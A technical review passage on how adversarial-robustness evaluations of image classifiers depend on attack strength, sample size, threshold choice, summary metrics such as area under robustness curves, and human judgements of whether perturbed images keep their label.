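*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2025) measured how much gradient attacks vary in quality. It tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks on five CIFAR-10 models and four ImageNet models. Each attack could use at most 2,000 forward and backward passes combined per image. For each image, the study treated the smallest perturbation found by any attack as the best known answer.

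Their score, called optimality, compares the area under the robustness curve from one attack with the area under the curve from the best known answers:

optimality = (a × ε₀ − A_attack) / (a × ε₀ − A_best)

Here a is the model's clean accuracy, and ε₀ is the threshold at which the best known curve reaches zero. Suppose a is 0.95 and ε₀ is 4, which gives a product of 3.8. If the best known area is 1.0 and an attack's area is 1.7, the attack's optimality is (3.8 − 1.7)/(3.8 − 1.0), or 75%. An attack scores 100% if it matches the best known perturbation size on every image, and 0% if it finds no adversarial examples up to ε₀. The published scores are averages over the models.

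The same algorithm could do well or badly depending on the implementation. APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. On ImageNet under L-infinity, the original code had an optimality of 39.1%, and the AdvLib library's version had 97%. Cinà and colleagues noticed that the original used cross-entropy, while AdvLib used a loss based on differences between the class scores before the network converts them to probabilities. That loss avoids the flat regions described above.

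The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which supplied the PGD and DeepFool attacks for Kotyan and Vargas, had a version of another attack, APGD, that performed worse than the original. On CIFAR-10, the toolbox's version scored 77.5% under L-infinity, against 97.5% for the original, and about 26% under L1, against 90.9%. By default it made five random starts where the original made one, so it used up its passes before trying smaller thresholds. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, quote the fall from 90.9% to 26% without saying that it applies to L1, although the fall under L-infinity was much smaller. This doesn't prove that the toolbox caused the poor PGD results of 2022, which came from a different attack and an early version of the library, but it is a reason to check them.

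A tester can detect a broken attack with a few fairly simple checks. An attack's success rate should reach 100% when the perturbation has no limit, and Carlini and colleagues treat a lower rate as a sign that the attack was applied incorrectly. Adding steps should raise the success rate until it levels off, and an attack with a larger threshold should succeed at least as often as one with a smaller threshold under the same norm. The 2022 runs of PGD and DeepFool each fail at least one of these checks.

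An attack can pass the checks and still be weak. With no limit on how many values it could change, an L0 version of PGD found an adversarial example for every CIFAR-10 image, but its optimality was only 66.7%. It often changed many more values than it needed to.

### What 100 images can show

Even a perfect attack would leave some uncertainty, because Kotyan and Vargas tested only 100 images. At ten pixels, the Few-Pixel Attack succeeded against ResNet on 85 of them. The standard error of that share is √(0.85 × 0.15 / 100), or 3.6 percentage points. Wilson's method, a common method for proportions, gives a 95% confidence interval of 77% to 91%.

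ResNet's success rate at one pixel is 12% in the main results and 29% in the comparison with gradient attacks. The authors say the figures may differ slightly because they used different images, but a 17-point gap is not slight. If both sets had 100 images, random sampling would produce a gap at least this large only about three times in a thousand.

All seven architectures have higher one-pixel success rates in the second set, by between 3 and 17 points. A harder set of images or an unreported change in the procedure could have raised them all. CapsNet's four L-infinity rates are identical in both tables (13, 34, 72 and 97%), which would be unlikely if the images were different. Whatever its cause, the change affects comparisons between models. At one pixel, ResNet was nine points more robust than CapsNet in the first set but equally robust in the second.

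The five-point margin used to count the most robust architectures allows for some chance variation, but it is too narrow. Suppose two models differ by five points on the same 100 images, and the attack breaks the weaker model on every image where it breaks the stronger one. The models then disagree on five images, and the stronger model survives on all five. If each disagreement were equally likely to go either way, all five would favour the same model with probability 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 1/16, or about 6%. Even this case, the most favourable for showing a real difference, does not meet the usual 5% standard.

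If some disagreements go the other way, the gap must be larger to be equally unlikely by chance. A split of ten images against two, which is a gap of eight points, has a probability of about 4% of arising by chance. In the main results at one colour level, WideResNet's rate was 15% and AllConv's was 9%, so WideResNet missed the five-point cut-off by one point. That difference is too small for the tally of top results to depend on.

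The largest differences are far too big to be sampling error. At three levels, for example, adversarial training reduced the success rate by 59 points. The trained model did ten points worse at one pixel, but ResNet's own result changed by more than that between the two sets of images, so this is weak evidence that L-infinity training makes a network more fragile to single-pixel changes.

Later evaluations use more images. Scionis and colleagues used 1,000 for each model and norm, which reduces the margin of error around 85% to about 2.2 points either way. Cinà and colleagues used all 10,000 images in the CIFAR-10 test set, which reduces it to about 0.7 points. A larger sample reduces only the sampling error, so a weak attack still overestimates robustness even on 10,000 images.

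### Stronger attacks for both norms

AutoAttack runs four attacks one after another, with no settings for the tester to tune. Two are versions of APGD, one with cross-entropy and the other with a loss based on raw class scores. The third, Fast Adaptive Boundary, uses gradients to look for a small perturbation that crosses the boundary between classes. The fourth, Square, is a black-box random search, so it can work on models where misleading gradients cause the other three to fail. The number of passes needed varies with the model. In tests by Scionis and colleagues, it ranged from fewer than 200 per image for very fragile models to more than 7,500 for the most robust ones.

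AutoAttack has no L0 version, so evaluators have had to choose their own L0 attack, and *AttackBench* shows how much that choice matters. The table lists the five best attacks for each norm on CIFAR-10, with their optimality in per cent. FMN, VFGA and PDPGD are other gradient attacks.

| Place | L0 attack | Optimality | L-infinity attack | Optimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | σ-zero | 98.4 | APGD, targeted | 97.6 |
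| 2 | FMN | 85.3 | APGD | 97.5 |
| 3 | VFGA | 80.2 | Basic iterative method | 94.6 |
| 4 | PGD for L0 | 66.7 | PGD | 93.2 |
| 5 | PDPGD | 39.3 | PDPGD | 90.8 |

PDPGD ranks fifth under both norms, but its optimality is 90.8% under L-infinity and 39.3% under L0. A tester who used it for both norms to keep the comparison fair would overestimate robustness much more under L0 than under L-infinity. Fifth place is also a weaker result under L0, because only six of the 102 implementations were for L0, compared with 33 for L-infinity.

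L0 is difficult for gradient methods because an entry counts as changed as soon as it moves at all, and moving it further makes no difference to the count. *σ-zero*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2025, introduces an attack of the same name that replaces the count with a smooth approximation:

L0(δ) ≈ Σ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ), with σ = 0.001

On the 0-to-1 scale, a change of 0.5 counts as 0.996 and a change of 0.01 as 0.09. In each round, the attack takes a gradient step that favours misclassification and a low approximate count, then resets every change below a cut-off to zero. The cut-off rises while the model misclassifies the picture, which removes more changes, and falls when the model classifies it correctly. After 1,000 rounds, the attack returns the adversarial example with the fewest changed colour values.

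The gain over earlier attacks can be very large. On a CIFAR-10 model trained against L1 perturbations, with at most 100 colour values changed, the robust error was 63.3% under Sparse-RS, a black-box attack, 67.5% under the L0 version of PGD and 98.5% under σ-zero. Switching from Sparse-RS to σ-zero therefore lowers the model's apparent robust accuracy from 36.7% to 1.5%. The paper warns that Sparse-RS is not a direct competitor, since it works without gradients. Sparse-RS still occasionally finds more errors. On one model for handwritten digits, with at most 24 values changed, it reached a robust error of 98.9%, against 98.1% for σ-zero.

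In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues built ensembles of minimum-norm attacks for all four norms. They started with a pool of seven attacks, three of which support L0. They also ran the attacks towards each of the nine most likely wrong classes and, where an attack allowed it, from five random starting points. They then had to divide a fixed number of passes among all these runs.

Their procedure begins with an empty ensemble and repeatedly adds passes where they raise average optimality the most per pass. It stops when it reaches the pass limit or finds no further improvement. They built ensembles with 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 passes per image. In the largest L0 ensemble, σ-zero receives 8,500 passes, PDPGD 3,200 and FMN 300.

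Scionis and colleagues used 17 defended models to choose the ensembles and 13 others to test them. Average optimality on the two groups never differed by more than 0.4 points, so the choices carried over well to new models. At 12,000 passes, the L0 ensemble's optimality was between 98.1% and 99.8% on the 13 test models. These percentages are relative to everything the attack pool could find, and the L0 pool contains only three algorithms, so a perturbation that all three miss would not lower the score.

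Under the other norms, the largest ensembles can be compared with AutoAttack. Across the whole robustness curve, they matched or beat its optimality on all 13 test models under L1, 12 under L2 and 10 under L-infinity. At the customary thresholds, they reduced the models' robust accuracy more than AutoAttack did, by an average of 1.5 points under L2 and 0.6 under L1, but AutoAttack was ahead by 0.2 points under L-infinity. There seems to be little room for stronger L-infinity attacks on these models, whereas older L0 scores may still be far too high. The attack budget also matters more under L0. Raising it from 4,000 to 8,000 passes changed the order of a few CIFAR-10 models under L0, but not under L2 or L-infinity.

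Kotyan and Vargas can fairly reply that they wanted a test for any classifier, including those without usable gradients. Every attack in *AttackBench* and in the 2026 ensembles needs gradients. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their ensembles cannot faithfully evaluate a defence that hides its gradients or includes non-differentiable steps. For such models, a black-box search may be the only option.

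Comparing a model that has gradients with one that doesn't is harder. If the tester uses gradient attacks only where they work, the model with gradients faces a stronger attack and may rank too low. Running a single black-box attack on both can also be unfair, because the attack may work better on one model than on the other, as the CapsNet trial showed. A better approach is to run several different black-box attacks on every model and keep the smallest perturbation found for each image. The tester can report results from gradient attacks separately where gradients are available. The 2026 method could accommodate this approach, because it combines attacks using only the sizes of the perturbations they find, and Scionis and colleagues suggest adding black-box attacks to the pool.

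## How far does the threshold change the ranking of models?

Even with a perfect attack, testers would have to choose a threshold. They can isolate its effect on the ranking by keeping the norm fixed and increasing the threshold from zero.

### Curves that cross

In place of a score at one threshold, Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, proposed a function of the threshold. For a classifier f, a norm n, and images x with correct labels y, the robustness curve is

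R(ε) = P(there is an x′ with n(x − x′) ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y)

The curve shows robust error, which is the share of images for which some perturbation of size at most ε produces an error. It starts at the ordinary error rate when ε is zero and never falls as ε grows. The lower curve therefore belongs to the more robust model.

The same paper defines a margin curve, which counts the images whose predicted label changes, whether or not it was originally correct. The curve starts at zero for every model, so it does not show clean errors, much like attack success rates.

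Two models' robustness curves can cross, so their ranking can depend on the threshold. Risse and colleagues illustrate this with two classifiers that both separate a toy data set perfectly. At some threshold ε, the first has a robust error of 0.5 and the second has an error of 0. At 2ε, the first still has an error of 0.5, but the second has an error of 1. This happens because the first classifier's boundary is close to half the points and far from the rest, while the second's is a moderate distance from all of them.

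Suppose model A fails on half its images after a change of 2 colour levels and on the other half after a change of 12, while model B fails on every image after a change of 6. A tester who chose a threshold of 5 would report robust accuracies of 50% for A and 100% for B. At a threshold of 10, A would still score 50%, but B would fall to 0%.

Risse and colleagues also prove that two classifiers can swap ranks any number of times as the threshold changes. For any two disjoint finite sets of thresholds, there are data and two classifiers such that the first classifier has the lower robust error at every threshold in one set and the second has it at every threshold in the other. The proof uses only points on a line and two classifiers that each assign class 1 to every point at or beyond a cut-off.

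The four levels of the combined test can serve as an example, with the first classifier ahead at 1 and 5 and the second ahead at 3 and 10. Put the first cut-off at 0 and the second at 100. Then place the data as follows:

- class 0: 20% of the points at −2 and 20% at −7
- class 1: 10% at 100.5, 20% at 104 and the remaining 30% at 300

Both classifiers label every point correctly. The class 0 points are close to the first cut-off but more than 100 away from the second, and the points just above 100 are close only to the second. We can therefore shape each curve without affecting the other.

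| Threshold | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust error, first classifier | 0% | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| Robust error, second classifier | 10% | 10% | 30% | 30% |

The order changes at every step. The main text of the paper omits the word "finite", but the theorem is false without it. For example, two curves that never fall cannot have one order at every rational threshold and the opposite order at every irrational one.

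### How often real models change places

A construction like this doesn't show how trained networks behave, but Risse and colleagues compared five trained versions of a small CIFAR-10 network on the full test set. The first three used ordinary training, adversarial training and a robust loss, respectively. The other two used maximum margin regularisation, which pushes the decision boundary away from the training images. One combined it with adversarial training, and the other applied it to L1 and L-infinity margins at once. The table gives robust errors under L-infinity.

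| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.60 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Adversarial training | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| Robust loss | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Margin with adversarial training | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Margin for two norms | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.91 |

Among the four robust methods, adversarial training ranks first at 1/255, third at 4/255 and last at 8/255. Four of the six pairs of methods change order between thresholds in the table. Two of those reversals depend on a one-point gap, which a slightly better attack could remove. The other two are reliable, and in them adversarial training falls behind the robust loss and the margin method that incorporates that loss.

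All three thresholds are within the range that papers on CIFAR-10 normally use, so a researcher could reasonably have picked any of them. Yet Risse and colleagues found that 12 of 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three leading conferences in 2019 and 2020 reported a single threshold. Five reported a few, and five examined the threshold extensively. Three of the last five studied randomised smoothing, a defence that gives each image its own certified radius, so plotting accuracy across thresholds takes little extra computation.

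*RobustBench*, the public leaderboard for robust models, still ranks them with AutoAttack at one threshold per norm. In *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026), every attack that takes a threshold runs at its software library's default, 8/255. The paper lists this among its limitations and calls a sweep over thresholds the most informative robustness check it omits. The threshold can also change the ranking of attacks, because an attack can do well at one threshold and poorly at another, as Cinà and colleagues point out.

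Training at one threshold may change the shape of a model's robustness curve. Risse and colleagues plotted curves for the margin method with adversarial training on two datasets of small grayscale images, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing. Both curves change slope near 0.1, the threshold used in training. They interpret this as a possible sign of overfitting, since a training method can move the decision boundary just past that threshold and gain little beyond it. A score measured at exactly that threshold would show the model at its best.

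The largest recent measurement is by Scionis and colleagues, who used AutoAttack to rank 20 CIFAR-10 defences and 10 ImageNet defences at ten thresholds. Under L2 on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 defences changed rank by at least five places across the thresholds. Under L-infinity on ImageNet, all ten changed rank by at least two places.

A small change in robust accuracy can move a model several places in the ranking. At the usual L2 threshold of 0.5, five of the CIFAR-10 models have robust accuracies between 64.2% and 65.8%, so a gain of less than two points would move the lowest above the other four. With 1,000 images, the standard error of each accuracy is about 1.5 points. Ranks also become less reliable at large thresholds, because the models differ by only a few surviving images.

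Another reason not to overstate the result is that, under L-infinity, Scionis and colleagues observed only one pair of defences that reversed order only above the customary threshold. At 4/255, one of these two ImageNet models leads the other by 54.1% to 45.3%, but it falls behind at larger thresholds. Any other L-infinity pair that changes order must do so at least once at or below the customary threshold.

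In one example under L2, a CIFAR-10 model trained against L-infinity perturbations leads another trained against L1, L2 and L-infinity together by 70.3% to 58.9% at a threshold of 0.5. The second model overtakes it at larger thresholds.

Some pairs of models rank the same at every threshold. Under L-infinity, for example, the robust-accuracy curve of the model trained against three norms lies entirely below that of the CIFAR-10 model with the highest DOI. This was already clear after 4,000 passes per image on the weaker model and 12,000 on the stronger one. More passes can only lower a curve, so running more on the weaker model could not close the gap, although a better attack on the stronger one could still narrow it.

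### Turning a curve into one number

When two curves cross, it is tempting to compare the areas under them. An image that first fails at a perturbation of size d counts as correct from threshold 0 up to d, so it adds a strip of length d to the area under the robust-accuracy curve. If the measurement stops at an upper limit T, the strip can be no longer than T. The area is therefore an average over images:

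area up to T = average of min(dᵢ, T)

Here dᵢ is the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the model fail on image i, or zero if the model fails on the unperturbed image. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance* (2023) lists the average smallest perturbation among the original definitions of adversarial robustness. The area is the same average, but with each dᵢ capped.

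Kotyan and Vargas calculate theirs with the trapezoidal rule:

AUC = Δnₐ (th₁/2 + th₂ + … + thₙ₋₁ + thₙ/2)

The thresholds th run up to 127, and nₐ is the number of images attacked. The calculation is easiest to understand one pair of neighbouring thresholds at a time. For each pair, it multiplies the number of images that the attack first breaks between the two thresholds by the average of those thresholds.

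For ResNet under L0, the four published levels allow a rough estimate of how much each group of images contributes to the area. The 12 images broken by one pixel contribute 12 × 0.5 = 6. The next 40, broken by three pixels, contribute 40 × 2 = 80. The following 21 contribute 21 × 4 = 84, and the 12 after that contribute 12 × 7.5 = 90. Together, these 85 images contribute about 260 of the published area of 674, so the other 15 contribute more than half.

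Scionis and colleagues use an integral called AUREC, the area under the robustness evaluation curve:

AUREC = ∫ ρ(ε) dε, from 0 to ε_min

Here ρ(ε) is robust accuracy, and ε_min is the threshold at which the best attack result leaves no image correctly classified. The optimality score in *AttackBench* also uses this area to compare attacks.

To compare defences, they first build a defence frontier. For each image, they take the largest dᵢ achieved by any model in the pool, as if a user could choose the best model separately for every picture. The Defense Optimality Index (DOI) is a model's area divided by the area under this frontier. Both integrals run to the threshold at which the frontier reaches zero. No image on any model survives beyond that point, so the cap has no effect and the index simplifies to

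DOI = (average dᵢ for the model) / (average of the largest dᵢ in the pool)

Suppose model A fails on two images at 2 and 12 levels, and model B fails on both at 6. The frontier distances are 6 and 12, which average 9. A's average is 7, so its DOI is 7/9, or 78%, and B's is 6/9, or 67%. Adding a stronger model to the pool would increase the denominator and lower both scores, but could not reverse their order.

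### The upper limit is a choice too

The DOI needs no reference threshold, but the range of integration still affects the ranking. The same two models show how:

| Upper limit of the area | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 8 levels | (2 + 8)/2 = 5 | 6 |
| 10 levels | (2 + 10)/2 = 6 | 6 |
| 16 levels | (2 + 12)/2 = 7 | 6 |

B is more robust if the area is computed up to a threshold of 8, and A is more robust if it is computed up to 16. A would also be more robust at a single threshold of 8, by 50% to 0%. If A's tougher image could withstand almost 60 levels instead of 12, A's average would rise from 7 to 31, even though its other image would be just as fragile. CapsNet's L0 area has the same problem because a dozen of its images remained unbroken.

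An area with no upper limit therefore gives large perturbations a lot of weight. The ranking also depends on the scale. On a logarithmic scale, going from 1 level to 2 counts as much as going from 10 to 20, and the comparison depends on the geometric mean of the distances. This mean is √(2 × 12) ≈ 4.9 for A and 6 for B, so B ranks higher even with no upper limit.

Other proposals make the choice of range explicit. *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) uses the area under the accuracy curve up to a maximum threshold, which it acknowledges the evaluator has to find. *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness* (2021) integrates accuracy over a chosen interval and divides by the accuracy at the start of that interval. The division removes differences in clean accuracy, so it can make an inaccurate model look better than it is, as attack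 success rate did with TVM.

*Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance* criticises an earlier measure that takes the entire area above the accuracy of random guessing, because the range does not depend on the model's planned use. The criticism applies equally to the DOI. Its range ends at the most resistant image on any model in the pool, which may be far beyond anything the user cares about. Scionis and colleagues themselves warn that an area cannot show whether a model is stronger against small changes or large ones, and advise users to consider which part of the curve matters to them.

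For the defences they tested, how much the ranking by robust accuracy at the customary threshold differs from the ranking by DOI depends on the norm. Their tables give both measures, computed with the same ensemble, so the rankings can be compared pair by pair. For L-infinity on CIFAR-10, the two rankings disagree on only 4 of 187 pairs, leaving out three ties at 0.0%. On ImageNet, they disagree on 4 of 45 pairs, and for L2 on CIFAR-10, on 28 of 190.

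Under L2, the two models whose training included L1 perturbations rise the most when models are ranked by DOI instead of by their score at a threshold of 0.5. The one trained against L1 alone rises from 14th to third, and the one trained against three norms rises from 15th to seventh. A single L-infinity score at 8/255 is therefore a much better guide to the whole curve than a single L2 score at 0.5, at least for these models. The L-infinity score still doesn't identify the best model overall, because the model that is first by DOI is only third at 8/255. The same comparison isn't possible for L0, which has no customary threshold in this benchmark.

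### What levels 1, 3, 5 and 10 capture

Kotyan and Vargas used four fixed threshold levels in place of the full curve to reduce computation. Their results show that one level would be too few. When the seven undefended architectures are ranked by attack success rate, moving from level 1 to level 10 reverses the order of 7 of the 21 pairs under L-infinity and 8 under L0. Switching between the two norms reverses only 3 pairs when the architectures are ranked by area under the curve. Areas are steadier because they average over many thresholds, but the threshold clearly deserves as much attention as the norm.

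Six of the seven L-infinity reversals involve gaps of at least eight percentage points at both thresholds. For example, at a threshold of one colour level, the Threshold Attack succeeds on 15% of images for WideResNet and 33% for ResNet, but at ten levels it succeeds on 100% for WideResNet and 83% for ResNet. Under L0, the only reversals that large involve CapsNet. A better search than the Threshold Attack might turn some of the L-infinity reversals into ties near 100%.

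Results at two levels can also determine the ranking at thresholds between them, because the error on a true robustness curve never falls as the threshold rises. If one model's error at level 10 is lower than another's at level 5, the first model must be ahead at every threshold from 5 to 10.

Under L-infinity, the adversarially trained ResNet passes this test against the plain one. Attacks on the trained model succeed 12%, 25% and 57% of the time at levels 3, 5 and 10, while attacks on the plain model succeed 33%, 71% and 76% of the time at levels 1, 3 and 5. Each rate for the trained model is below the plain model's rate at the next lower tested level, so the trained model is more robust across the whole range from 1 to 10, as far as these attacks can measure. DenseNet's lead over the plain ResNet is less certain. Attacks on DenseNet succeed 72% of the time at level 5, slightly above the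 plain ResNet's 71% at level 3, so the two curves could cross twice between those levels without affecting the results at either.

For undefended networks, the tested thresholds leave out the most detail between levels 1 and 3, where the L-infinity attack success rate on WideResNet rises from 15% to 97%. Testing level 2 would show where most of that increase occurs. The customary threshold of 8 is also missing, since it falls between the tested levels 5 and 10, which makes the results harder to compare with those in other papers.

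For defended models, the test's highest threshold is too low. At a threshold of ten levels, the attack still fails on 43% of images for the adversarially trained ResNet, and the four scores don't show what threshold it would need to succeed on them. The L0 half has the same limitation. Two of the defences tested by Scionis and colleagues were trained against L0 perturbations of size 120. Even if that number counts colour values, three per pixel, it allows changes to at least 40 pixels, four times the maximum in the combined test.

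Where two models' robustness curves cross can also depend on the norm. Risse and colleagues give an example of two linear classifiers whose curves cross under L2 but not under L-infinity. A tester who finds a stable order across the L-infinity levels therefore still has to check the L0 levels.

For models with usable gradients, a minimum-norm attack makes fixed levels unnecessary because it returns a distance for every image. A black-box tester could get the complete curve from level 1 to level 10 with no more runs than the four fixed levels require, by starting near the middle and halving the range after each run. Each image has eleven possible outcomes, since it either first fails at one of the ten levels or survives them all, and halving identifies the outcome in at most four runs per norm. However, if the attack missed an adversarial example at one level, the tester would continue in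 the wrong half of the range.

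## How large can a threshold be before the correct answer changes?

A robustness test counts a changed prediction as an error on the assumption that the picture still shows the same thing. A large enough threshold breaks that assumption under any norm. At an L-infinity threshold of 127 levels, for instance, an attacker can bring every colour value to 127 or 128, which turns any photograph plain grey. Kotyan and Vargas extended their curves to 127, so the upper end of those curves allows perturbations that erase the picture.

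As the threshold grows, people at first can't see the change. Later they see it but still name the same object, and eventually the picture shows something else or nothing recognisable. A changed prediction is an error as long as people would still give the original label, even if they can see the change. Once the picture clearly shows a different object, a model that keeps its old prediction is wrong.

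### When people can see the change

Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, asked 330 people whether pictures of birds had been altered. Each person saw ten photographs in five versions, the original and copies attacked at L-infinity thresholds of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, all at 224 by 224 pixels. People almost always missed the smallest changes, but they noticed most changes at 4/255 and more than 80% at 8/255, the usual threshold for CIFAR-10.

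The conditions made detection fairly easy. Participants knew that some pictures were altered, had seen an example of the noise at 8/255, and saw the same bird several times. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, a 2026 paper on attacking models that take both pictures and text, found much lower detection rates. Its participants labelled 25 attacked and 25 clean pictures, and flagged 27.4% of the attacked ones at a threshold of 8/255 and 42% at 16/255.

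The attack itself probably explains part of the difference. In another experiment from the same paper, ten people looked at 40 pictures, ten from each of four attacks, all at a threshold of 16, and picked the 20 that looked most altered. They picked 84% of the pictures from one attack, 54% from another, and about 30% from each of the other two. This shows that attacks with the same threshold can differ greatly in how visible they are. The figures aren't detection rates, though, because every picture had been attacked and people had to choose exactly half.

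Visibility also depends on where in the picture the change falls. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) reports that a perturbation of 4/255 is visible in flat areas such as sea or sky. It also used a model of human vision to put larger changes into textured areas. The largest change per picture then averaged 14.5 levels, yet the result was very hard to notice. The author judged this by eye, without a participant study, but it illustrates a weakness of L-infinity, which allows the same change in a clear sky as in a patch of grass.

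Some papers measure distortion with software instead of asking people. *RAID* (Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) does this for a dataset of attacked images meant for testing detectors of AI-generated images. It uses SSIM, which compares local structure and equals 1 for identical images, and LPIPS, which compares features from a trained network and equals 0 for identical images.

| L-infinity threshold | LPIPS | SSIM |
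|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 0.09 | 0.85 |
| 16/255 | 0.24 | 0.63 |
| 32/255 | 0.40 | 0.47 |

Distortion is clearly lowest at 8/255, but Eddoubi and colleagues decline to call even those perturbations imperceptible, because a low value on either measure doesn't prove that people can't see the change. *How Much Do ℓ₁ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) gives the same caution about its own LPIPS results. Papers that describe 8/255 as invisible need evidence from people, and the bird study is evidence against that description.

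### When people stop giving the original label

If people can see a change but still recognise the object, the test remains valid. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) checked whether people still recognise the objects in CIFAR-10 images attacked at 8/255. They trained a model that reached 73.71% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and misclassified 2,629 attacked test images. Three people sorted those images into the ten classes and rated their confidence in each answer as high or low.

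If people would have labelled the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%, which means about 64% on the 2,629 images they saw. People also mislabel some of these tiny photographs when they are unaltered, so the attack didn't cause all of the ten-point shortfall. The paper reports that accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the originals. Depending on whether that means percentage points or a relative fall, people mislabelled 11% or 15% of the originals, which accounts for three or four of the ten points.

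Bartoldson and colleagues classed 727 of the images as invalid. They counted an image as valid if at least two of the four answers, from the three people and GPT-4, were right, or if one person was right with high confidence. On 39% of the invalid images, the model and most of the people made the same mistake, often because the picture now seemed to show an object of the wrong class. The rest showed no clear object. Excluding the 727 images raises the model's robust accuracy to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%.

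Only three people labelled the images, and all of them belonged to the research team. The result also depends on the model under attack. Earlier work cited in the paper found that perturbations made against robust networks can mislead people even when they have plenty of time, while those made against ordinary networks misled people only under time pressure. An attack on a less robust model at 8/255 might therefore produce far fewer invalid images. This is a problem for the paper's proposal to drop invalid images from the benchmark, because a list compiled from attacks on one model may not suit another.

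*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) describes a similar effect on a small scale. Fort showed a lecture audience two pictures attacked within 8/255. The attack had changed a model's answer from house to road in one and from sea to mountain in the other. Asked to choose from a few classes, the audience mostly picked the model's new answers. Fort reports no head count and had helped to develop the defence under attack, so this illustrates the effect but does not replicate it.

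He wrote his note mainly to correct an error in another team's attack. The code was meant to keep perturbations within 8/255, but it added them up over successive rounds, so they reached as much as 160/255. The damage is obvious in an example at 83/255. Looking at the attacked pictures is therefore also an easy way to check the code.

### When the object changes but the prediction doesn't

An ordinary attack looks for a changed prediction, so it can't reveal a model that wrongly keeps its prediction after the object has changed. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, built attacks to find such failures, which they call invariance-based adversarial examples. If f is the model's label and O is the label people give, the two kinds of example are:

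- ordinary: f(x′) ≠ f(x), but O(x′) = O(x)
- invariance-based: f(x′) = f(x), but O(x′) ≠ O(x)

In both cases the perturbation must stay within the threshold. A standard robustness test would score the invariance-based example as a success for the model.

The experiments used MNIST, a set of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits. To alter an 8, the attack slightly rotates, shifts and resizes training images of other digits and picks the one closest to the 8. The L0 version then groups the pixels that differ into clusters and copies only some of the clusters into the 8, using a generative model to choose the result that looks most like a real digit. The L-infinity version changes every pixel's value towards that of the other digit as far as the threshold allows.

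Forty people labelled the results, which were mixed with unaltered digits. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020), a later version of the study by largely the same team, added a larger L-infinity threshold and pictures that one of the authors had altered by hand. The table gives L-infinity sizes on the 0-to-1 scale, so 0.3 is about 77 levels.

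| Attack | Size of the change | Pictures with a new label |
|---|---|---|
| L0, automatic | 25.9 pixels on average | 55% |
| L-infinity, automatic | 0.3 | 21% |
| L-infinity, by hand | 0.3 | 26% |
| L-infinity, automatic | 0.4 | 37% |
| L-infinity, by hand | 0.4 | 88% |

The first two rates are probably somewhat too high for the strict rule that at least 70% of people agree on the new label. Tramèr and colleagues report that 55 of the 100 L0 pictures met this rule, 34 kept their old label and 18 produced no consensus, but these counts add up to 107. The 2019 text gives 48 instead of 55, which makes the total 100, and 14 instead of 21 for L-infinity. The higher figures may include every picture for which a new label was the most common answer. Even by the lower figures, both norms allow the correct class to change at sizes for which researchers had claimed robustness.

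One model in the study came with a proof that, for at least 87% of test digits, no L-infinity perturbation up to 0.4 could make it give a label other than the original. On the 100 pictures altered automatically at 0.4, the model gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the 50 pictures altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is mathematically correct, but when people no longer agree with the original label, it guarantees an answer they consider wrong.

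Tramèr and colleagues also argue that robust training makes this problem worse. On the L0 pictures whose label had changed, an undefended network matched people's labels 80% of the time, compared with 27% to 58% for the robust models. This comparison depends heavily on the undefended network. In the 2019 version, the undefended network scored 54%, slightly below two of the robust models. Better evidence comes from networks trained at a series of L-infinity thresholds from 0 to 0.4. The larger the training threshold, the less often the network matched people's labels on the altered digits.

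Ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal the problem because MNIST digits are centred and cleaned up, and the test set contains no pictures like the altered ones. A network can also exploit regularities that have little to do with a digit's shape. One example from Tramèr and colleagues is the number of bright pixels, which helps to identify an 8 in MNIST and hardly changes under an L-infinity perturbation of 0.4.

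Finding a measure of distance that avoids this problem is as hard as classifying the digits. Suppose that one change of size 5 turns a 3 into a 5, while another of size 8 leaves it a 3. A model that is robust only up to size 4 may fail on the harmless change, and a model that is robust up to size 8 must misclassify the new 5. To rule out such cases, the measure would have to place every picture of a 3 closer to the original than any picture of another digit. Anyone who had such a measure could classify digits perfectly by finding the nearest labelled example. Choosing L0 and L-infinity over other norms therefore can't guarantee valid pictures, though Kotyan and Vargas hoped it would help, because the threshold also has to be low enough.

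### How the limit depends on the data

Risse and colleagues suggest judging a threshold against the distance between classes. They measured the distance between the two closest pictures with different labels in subsets of several data sets. The table gives these distances on the 0-to-1 scale. They didn't measure them for L0.

| Data set | Picture size | L-infinity | L2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
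| MNIST | 28 × 28, grey | 0.88 | 3.03 | 19.16 |
| German traffic signs | 32 × 32, colour | 0.07 | 0.90 | 31.46 |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32, colour | 0.27 | 3.61 | 130.77 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 64 × 64, colour | 0.27 | 5.24 | 369.29 |

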